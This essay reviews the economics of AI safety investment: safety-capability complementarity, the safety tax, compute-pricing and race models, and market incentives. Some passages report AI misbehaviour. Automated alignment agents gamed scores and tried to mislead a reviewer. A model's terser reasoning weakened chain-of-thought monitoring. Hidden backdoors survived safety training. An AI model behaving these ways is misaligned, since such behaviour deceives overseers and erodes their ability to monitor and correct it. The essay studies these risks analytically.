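Safety and capability are complements in payoffs when this expression is positive. The first term is positive as long as capability earns money and safety lowers the risk, because safety then makes the developer more likely to keep what the extra capability earns. The sign of the second term depends on whether a given amount of safety work removes more or less risk as systems become more capable. If it removes at least as much, the whole expression is positive. If it removes less, safety and capability are still complements if earnings grow by a larger percentage than the risk reduction shrinks.

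A safeguard that cuts the probability of failure by 10 percentage points is worth €10 million on a system that would earn €100 million. On a more capable system that would earn €120 million, the safeguard is worth €12 million if the cut is still 10 points. If the cut is only 5 points, the safeguard is worth €6 million, so the added capability has made it less valuable. The safeguard is worth the same on both systems if it cuts the probability by about 8.3 points on the more capable one.

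Safety work and capability work are probably complements for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drives well but crashes often. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses this example, but distinguishes it from a decision about where the car may drive. Letting the car drive itself on city streets as well as highways makes it more useful, but keeping it equally safe then costs more.

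Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader argument that safety and capability work complement each other. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As AI agents take on longer tasks, checking becomes the bottleneck, and the agents' value depends on how much of their work people can verify. Easier verification would therefore make capable agents more valuable. The argument is theoretical, and they don't expect companies to solve the problem by themselves. They think it will often be in a company's own interest to deploy agents without checking them, because other people bear much of the risk.

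### The same technique as a rival in the budget

A safety technique can raise the return on capability work and still take resources away from it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, and each unit used for training adds €1 million to what the system earns if nothing goes wrong. Without monitoring, there is a 30% chance that a failure wipes out the earnings. A monitoring system would reduce that chance to 10% but would take 20 units to run.

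| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left for training | 100 units | 80 units |
| Chance of keeping the earnings | 70% | 90% |
| Value of one more unit of training | €0.7 million | €0.9 million |
| Expected value | €70 million | €72 million |

Monitoring raises the value of each unit of training by €200,000, so it is a complement to training in payoffs, but it also leaves the developer with 20 fewer units to train with. This developer does slightly better with monitoring. For a developer with only 80 units of compute, monitoring would lower expected value from €56 million to €54 million. Monitoring breaks even at a budget of 90 units.

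A larger budget helps here only because monitoring takes a fixed amount of compute. If it took a quarter of the developer's compute at any scale, no budget would be large enough to make it worthwhile. In practice, monitoring often takes more compute as more people use the system. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses of GPT-6 Astra that involve tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

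The safety tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For Astra, the tax also included time, because OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards until it did. The tax can be negative when a safety technique also improves capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier findings on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some performance after this training, while models with 13 and 52 billion did better on tests where they had to answer without worked examples.

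### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues built a model of the safety tax in which developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety. If C is a developer's performance, and Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute it spends on performance and safety, then

C = b·Xp^β and s = a·Xs^α·C^(−θ).

Here, s is the odds that this developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or a probability of 80%. The parameters β and α set how well extra compute turns into performance and safety, while a and b are productivity factors. The safety tax depends on θ. With safety spending unchanged, a 1% increase in performance lowers s by about θ%. A negative θ means better performance makes safety easier.

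Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner earns a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Any developer can cause the disaster in the main version of the model, while only the winner can in another version. Jensen and colleagues found the Nash equilibria numerically, by repeatedly adjusting each developer's spending in response to the others' until nothing changed. Their results are not mathematically proven, but they held for every set of parameters tested.

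When developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. A higher price leads everyone to buy less compute for both safety and performance. Less safety spending makes a disaster more likely, but lower performance makes it less likely, and θ determines which effect is larger. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster halves both kinds of spending. That chance rises to about 83% if θ is 1.5, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls to about 77% if θ is 0.5. In the full game, developers can also change how they split their compute, but the dividing value is still θ = 1.

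This condition can also be stated in terms of spending. To keep s constant, a developer must increase its safety compute in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If this exponent is above 1, safety spending has to grow faster than performance spending just to keep the same level of risk, so more expensive compute helps. If it is below 1, safety needs a shrinking share of the budget as systems improve, so cheaper compute is better.

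Canale tried to measure exponents of this kind on small open models. They describe how quickly the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. The compute needed to make text classifiers resistant to attack grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.89, which was too close to 1 for Canale to draw a conclusion. If larger systems behaved the same way, the effort needed for safety would grow more slowly than model size, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, making compute more expensive would then backfire.

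One author's preprint is limited evidence, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. For false answers and risky attitudes, the exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, results from small models underestimate the exponent at large scale, because the fastest-growing problem eventually takes up most of the effort. Another test involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour, but when it was unknown, safety training failed at four of the five model sizes. The effort that safety requires therefore depends heavily on whether the developer knows what to look for.

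Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising compute for only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes the probability of a disaster as low as desired, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This wouldn't strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake as well as for winning. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, since rivals may put less into safety to keep up. If θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the less productive one, but if θ is very high, subsidising neither is best.

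Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always better either. If one developer believes safety is hard and its rival thinks it is trivial, subsidising the worried one is better, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer, it can be better to subsidise the less careful one. That reduces the pressure on the developer most inclined to neglect safety, while the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that price changes alone don't look especially promising. He thinks a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better, which seems right, since a discount on all compute also pays for performance.

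### AI systems as alignment researchers

Frontier models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can also speed up alignment research. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study with several Anthropic researchers.

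Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used the score to choose what to do next. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

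The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, the distance between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. The best method for each failure also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

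In Anthropic's headline result for deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents could make around 150 attempts and keep the best. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

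In a further experiment, closer to what a developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result covers only the ten chosen failures, and the score comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. It is still encouraging that a weaker model could improve a stronger one this much.

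Monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. But they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the tests.

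Researchers can already measure the failures discussed so far, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with a critical error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then raise its estimate of the danger threshold, although the real threshold hadn't changed. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that when one AI system checks another and both have the same blind spots, a clean result creates false confidence.

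Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit, and cite Bowkis as a reason for studying failures with clear scores. They also point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work. If capability research continues to get quick feedback and alignment research doesn't, capable models will speed up both but may help capability research more.

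### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Capability can also make an existing safeguard less effective. Many AI models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes tests of this monitoring in Astra's system card. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Depending on the test, the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

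The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it could see only the chain of thought, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer, though not in every test. When the monitor could see only actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributed part of this improvement to a quirk of the tests but considered part of it real, because Astra's final answers in some tests more openly acknowledged what had influenced them. When the monitor had access to everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

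OpenAI also asked the models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. The test measures ability, so it provides little evidence about whether Astra would do this without being instructed to.

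A model that solves a problem with less writing is cheaper to run but gives a monitor less to read. The monitor then removes less risk from the more capable model, which can make the second term of the payoff formula negative. This loss matters less if Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, as OpenAI's tests suggested. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

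Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Some outside experts were more worried about Astra's design than about the test results. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times and so allow more computation without written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the design had not necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor, but that other companies might copy it and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. One company's efficiency gain could therefore weaken a safeguard that every company uses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

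### Do more capable models score better on safety?

If safety came automatically with capability, developers would not need to invest in it separately. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two are correlated. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the common factor behind their results on twelve ordinary benchmarks. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on various safety benchmarks. They counted a correlation below 40% as low; the capability benchmarks, for comparison, had an average correlation of 67.5%.

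| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

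Ren and colleagues used the term safetywashing for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and warned that this is easy when a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability. A larger model might score better on ETHICS simply because it knows more about morality. Scores on benchmarks that measure how models tend to behave correlated negatively with capability, as more capable models were more sycophantic and made more harmful choices. Ren and colleagues only tentatively suggested this difference between knowledge and behaviour, and advised measuring each benchmark's correlation instead of guessing it.

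Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their tendency to avoid unsafe choices when acting as agents. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to harmful requests, though larger models did worse within several families, including Llama and Qwen. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, and how developers aligned a model mattered more than size alone.

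The relationship between model size and sycophancy can even reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, where higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second is small. Larger models are therefore not always more sycophantic, and changes in training probably explain much of the reversal.

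A safety score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning actions in the physical world. As the models got larger, their planning ability rose about twice as fast as their share of safe plans and about six times as fast as their awareness of danger. The larger models looked safer mostly because more of their plans worked. A developer that relied on the overall safety score would overestimate how far its threshold had risen.

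### Does progress in capability pay for safety?

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains how capability research could increase investment in safety. It considers a developer that cares about the right risks but is under pressure, perhaps because a rival is a year behind. If each further gain in capability is worth less than the one before, anything that makes this developer more powerful will lead it to give up more usefulness for safety. In the monitoring example, the developer runs the monitor if it has 100 units of compute but not if it has 80.

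The main weakness is that advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversations and hacking. When a developer makes a breakthrough, its rivals may soon have it too, leaving the developer under as much pressure as before. Redwood Research acknowledges that this makes the effect weaker than one would naively expect.

Capability progress could also weaken safety tools faster than it builds them. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. But it also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, probably because of better training. A larger safety budget isn't enough if the tools it pays for become less effective. For example, if a developer spends 50% more on safety but each euro removes half as much risk, it ends up with 25% less protection.

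The two readings seem to apply to different problems. Capable models already make failures cheaper to fix when there is a reliable test for them, and a richer developer can run more of these models. But when the evidence of a failure is in a model's hidden reasoning, or appears only after days of work, the tools for detecting it are getting weaker and AI researchers have no score to improve. Much therefore depends on how many dangerous failures developers can learn to measure before those failures become catastrophic, and on whether a developer that finds a better safeguard keeps the extra safety or uses it to build something more capable.

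Redwood Research also warns that many developers under pressure from employees, regulators or the public will choose the cheapest safety measures that satisfy those groups, rather than the ones that remove the most risk per euro. Extra spending might then go to measures that are easy to explain and verify but have little effect on the danger threshold. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which aims to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned, since outsiders can check control measures more reliably than alignment.

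## Why racing developers underinvest in safety

Even without a race, a developer can spend its safety budget well and still set the budget too low. It pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, because a catastrophe would also harm its rivals and the public. Racing makes this worse, since putting time and compute into safety may let a rival win.

### The shortfall without a race

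Safety knowledge is the accumulated methods and understanding that lower the risk at a given capability level. Let S now be the amount that developers share, and suppose it cuts the probability of catastrophe from p0 to p0·e^(−S). Each unit then costs c and removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A catastrophe would cost each of the N developers L, including lost future profits, and everyone else E in total.

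A self-interested developer, acting alone, chooses S to minimise

cS + L·p0·e^(−S).

It keeps buying safety knowledge until a little more would cost as much as the expected loss it prevents. The remaining risk is then

p0·e^(−S) = c/L.

Society would count everybody's losses and reduce the risk to c/(NL + E). With three developers, and a public that would lose seven times as much as any one of them (N = 3 and E = 7L), that is c/(10L). The developer therefore leaves ten times as much risk as society would. The factor of ten doesn't depend on the price of safety or on the initial risk, as long as that risk is high enough for the developer to buy any safety.

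For example, let p0 be 50%, c €1 billion and L €20 billion. The developer spends €2.3 billion and leaves a risk of 5%, whereas society would spend €4.6 billion and leave 0.5%. By saving €2.3 billion, the developer adds €9 billion to the total expected loss. If p0 is proportional to capability, the danger threshold for any given tolerance is also a tenth of what it would be at society's level of spending.

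An agreement among the developers would fix only part of this. If all three acted as one company, they would count their combined loss of 3L and stop at a risk of about 1.7%, still more than three times society's level, because they would still leave out the public's losses. Courts could in principle make developers pay for those losses, but a company can't pay more than it owns (lawyers call this being judgment-proof), and it may also expect the government to bail it out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists both problems among the distortions that insurers might correct, and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risks. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in that remedy, but the diagnosis is standard economics.

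### The extra cost of safety in a race

In a race, safety work also lowers a developer's chance of winning, which is a form of the safety tax. Let d be the winnings a developer expects to lose for each unit of safety knowledge it buys. Its private cost per unit is then c + d, and it stops buying when the risk falls to (c + d)/L. If d is €2 billion in the example above, the developer buys only 1.2 units and leaves a risk of 15%, thirty times what society would choose.

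Society has little reason to count d as a loss, because when one developer loses the prize another wins it. It is still a loss to the developer, and its size depends on the state of the race. A company with a two-year lead can spend an extra month on testing at almost no risk to its position, but a company with a two-week lead could fall behind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast developers race, with safety effort held fixed. The paper attributes 44% to 65% of the extra catastrophe risk to the contest, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is, and the rest to the externality. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that both parts are too large to ignore.

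### Publishing safety knowledge or keeping it secret

When a developer publishes a safety method, every developer can use it, and everyone's danger threshold rises. But this also tempts developers to let somebody else pay. In the example without a race, no developer wants more than 2.3 units of safety investment in total, no matter who buys them. If one company buys them all, the others buy nothing. If a government pays for one unit, the developers cut their own spending by one unit and the risk stays at 5%. Public money lowers the risk only once it pays for more than the developers would have bought themselves.

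Real research is less interchangeable than this, so a government programme would probably not displace company spending euro for euro. Trout still lists spillovers to rivals and large upfront costs among the reasons frontier companies do too little safety research.

Keeping safety knowledge secret prevents free riding but wastes money. Suppose each of the three developers accounts for a third of the initial risk and keeps its safety knowledge to itself. Each then spends €1.2 billion and stops when the risk from its own systems is 5%. Together they spend €3.6 billion, over one and a half times what they would spend under sharing, and leave a total risk of about 15%, three times what it would be under sharing. A developer might still prefer secrecy if its safety methods make its product better in ways that rivals can't copy.

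Free riding can also occur when each side's precautions affect both sides. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modeled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. They found that the race gets more dangerous as the eventual loser's safety investment matters more relative to the winner's, because each state can rely on the other's precautions. When precautions benefit both states, a given amount of safety work achieves more, but each state may do less of it.

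### A race with a leader and a pursuer

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, x − s, finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

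Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so teams don't mind who wins when e is 0 and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of the safety scale, but if µ is 10, it cannot do so even by giving up all safety.

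Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

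The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, so its equilibrium safety is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it has no reason to, because a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's success, which it values half as much. If the enmity were 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster would be 80%.

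The lead is a matter of chance, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all possible capabilities. They did this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
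| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With n teams, a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has a 1/n chance of winning, so adding rivals makes it less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. When capabilities are public, a larger field makes it more likely that the top two teams are close together. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

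Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because then no team can learn that a rival is close behind or that it must take risks to have a chance of winning. However, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

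This result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a team with a lower score can win. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, public information is safer, because some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less. It would therefore be rash to oppose transparency about AI capabilities based on the 2013 model, especially since regulators and outside researchers need the same information.

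Armstrong and colleagues' model has no danger threshold, because risk depends only on safety and a more capable AI is no more dangerous than a weaker one. Greater capability even makes the winner safer, by giving it a lead that lets it take more precautions. The model also leaves out everyone who isn't in the race. It shows that competition alone can make developers neglect a danger that would ruin them too, but it understates how much they would underinvest in safety if a technology's danger grows with its power.

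Sharing the prize weakens the competition directly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the same model a promise by all firms that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 28% if the winner has to donate half its profits and everyone values the donation at 80% of what they would get from keeping the money. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous, but the winner might be powerful enough to break it when the donation is due.

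### Splitting an industry into more firms

In the 2013 model, each new team brings its own capability, so it is hard to tell whether the danger comes from more competitors or more resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the two. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources can be held fixed, and when more firms share that total, each puts a larger fraction into speed. The industry then reaches AGI sooner, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

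They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative even for the firms, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a firm that stays out will suffer from a catastrophe just as much as one that takes part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

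Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limits on compute might therefore help in a crowded industry and do harm in a concentrated one. Jensen and colleagues found that the effect of compute prices is also conditional, but in their model it depends on how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves.

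Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, and Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge. This doesn't settle whether regulators should allow AI companies to merge, since mergers can also raise prices and concentrate power. A less drastic option is for one firm to commit credibly to going slowly, in which case its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. Such a commitment is hard to make credible because breaking it could win the race.

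### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

Dziuda's reasoning suggests that the size of a catastrophe might have no effect on the decision to race. Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument formally. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins a prize V after paying a cost I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

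Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves πV > I. This condition doesn't contain D, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter players from leading.

Let V be 100, I 10, D 1,000 and π 80%. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each player would rather deploy first, even though both expect to lose. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −330 and −400, but the advantage of leading is still 70. Racing players deploy once V reaches 12.5. A player that compared deployment with nobody deploying would wait until V reached 262.5, and a social planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it reached 512.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

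The result depends on the follower facing exactly the risk that the leader would have created. In other words, if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately, with a system that is just as unsafe. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy later, after more safety research, and that its system would be safe with probability π′. Leading then pays only if

πV − I > (π′ − π)D.

D now matters, because the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the safety improvement needed to make waiting the better choice. In the example, the player waits if it expects the delay to make the rival's system more than 7 percentage points safer. If D is 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.7 points.

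Tan's assumptions about safety research show how long a delay this would take. He assumes that the probability of a safe system rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If four years of research had brought it to 80%, about 13 more months would bring it to 87%, while about one more month would add 0.7 percentage points. The cancellation is nearly exact for a rival that is ready to deploy tomorrow, but not for one that is a year behind and still doing safety research.

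Tan also considers unequal risks, but in the opposite direction. If a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it more eager to deploy first, because it thinks it is saving the world from a worse system. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it follows from the same algebra with π larger than π′. Both cases show that D cancels only when the two risks are equal, and developers' investment in safety can easily make them unequal. Tan's main model leaves out that investment and treats the rate of safety learning as given.

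He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Their players choose whether to start racing, whereas his are already racing, and each expects the other to deploy even if it waits. If the rival might not deploy at all, D can deter deployment again. In the example with D = 1,000, the chance of that would have to be more than 35%.

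Even when the cancellation holds, it applies only to the choice between leading and following. In the example, making the system one percentage point safer is worth 11 to the leader, and 10 of that comes from the lower chance of losing D. A player who will deploy regardless therefore still has a reason to invest in safety, and that reason is stronger when the potential catastrophe is larger. As derived earlier, the player invests too little because it ignores other people's losses and might lose the race by taking longer.

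### Customers who pay for safety

These models leave out customers, who tend to abandon a company that sells an unreliable product. If buyers can tell which systems are safer and will pay more for them, safety spending could help a developer compete, which would make the cost d in the race formula smaller or even negative.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an industry in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer,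 with diminishing returns.

The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. It counts all of this as a gain, although much of it is a loss to others. For example, under Tsoy's formulas, four firms selling moderately similar products can each invest about 40% more in safety than the industry as a whole would choose.

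Competing firms invest more in safety here than a coordinated industry would, but adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. Each firm earns less profit as the number of firms rises, and Tsoy finds that its own target for safety falls too. Investment can also exceed what the industry wants and still be too low once consumers' benefits are counted. In the same four-firm example, the firms fall about 6% short of the level that maximises the combined benefit to firms and consumers, and that measure doesn't directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers.

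The provider, whose position is closer to a frontier developer's, may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it can recover only part of that benefit through fees. All the firms would gain if they paid the provider to do more, but they negotiate fees separately, so this doesn't happen. When the provider does more, the firms may do less, although total safety doesn't fall. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

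His model covers frequent, less serious errors, such as toxic language, and excludes catastrophic risks. He assumes that a firm pays for the accidents it causes and that more safety data doesn't make the product less useful. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that a single irreversible accident ruins everyone and that precautions always slow the team down. Both models can be right, because they describe different failures. Trout makes a similar distinction, arguing that markets discipline companies fairly well for accidents that harm their own customers, but much less well for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

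Some safety work may both appeal to customers and help prevent catastrophe. Customers don't want an AI agent that ignores instructions and deletes files, and training it not to might also make it less likely to attack an outside network. Customers would then pay for part of the protection against catastrophe without intending to. They have less reason to pay for safeguards against rare dangers they will never see in ordinary use, such as theft of the model's weights or the model helping someone else build a biological weapon.

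### What developers have done

Anthropic is an important test of the race model because it has presented itself as unusually concerned about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The model predicts this kind of change because a promise to pause puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when competitors are close than when they are far behind.

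But the saviour premium also predicts the policy change. A company that believes its rivals are less careful might conclude that pausing would make the world more dangerous. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In his model, when D is 1,000, a player that thinks its system is 5 percentage points safer than its rival's gains 50 from deploying first, on top of the 70 it gains from the race itself. We can't tell from the policy change alone whether Anthropic acted out of commercial pressure or sincere concern, or how much it spends on safety.

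OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which was working towards an automated alignment researcher. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the commitment. If the report is right, it is good evidence that a fast-growing company may not keep a voluntary promise of resources. Tan treats the closure as a sign that companies are cutting safety to gain speed. That is possible, but closing one team doesn't show what happened to total safety spending, because the company could have moved the staff and computers to other safety projects.

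Even with an accurate figure for safety spending, we couldn't tell whether it was too low. Gan assumes that a racing developer puts 5% of its compute into safety, but whether 5% is too little depends on the initial risk, how much risk each euro removes and the losses to everyone else, none of which appears in a company's accounts. In the example at the start, even society would buy no safety knowledge if the initial risk were below 0.5%. Safety spending is also hard to measure, since training a chatbot to follow instructions could count as either safety work or product development.

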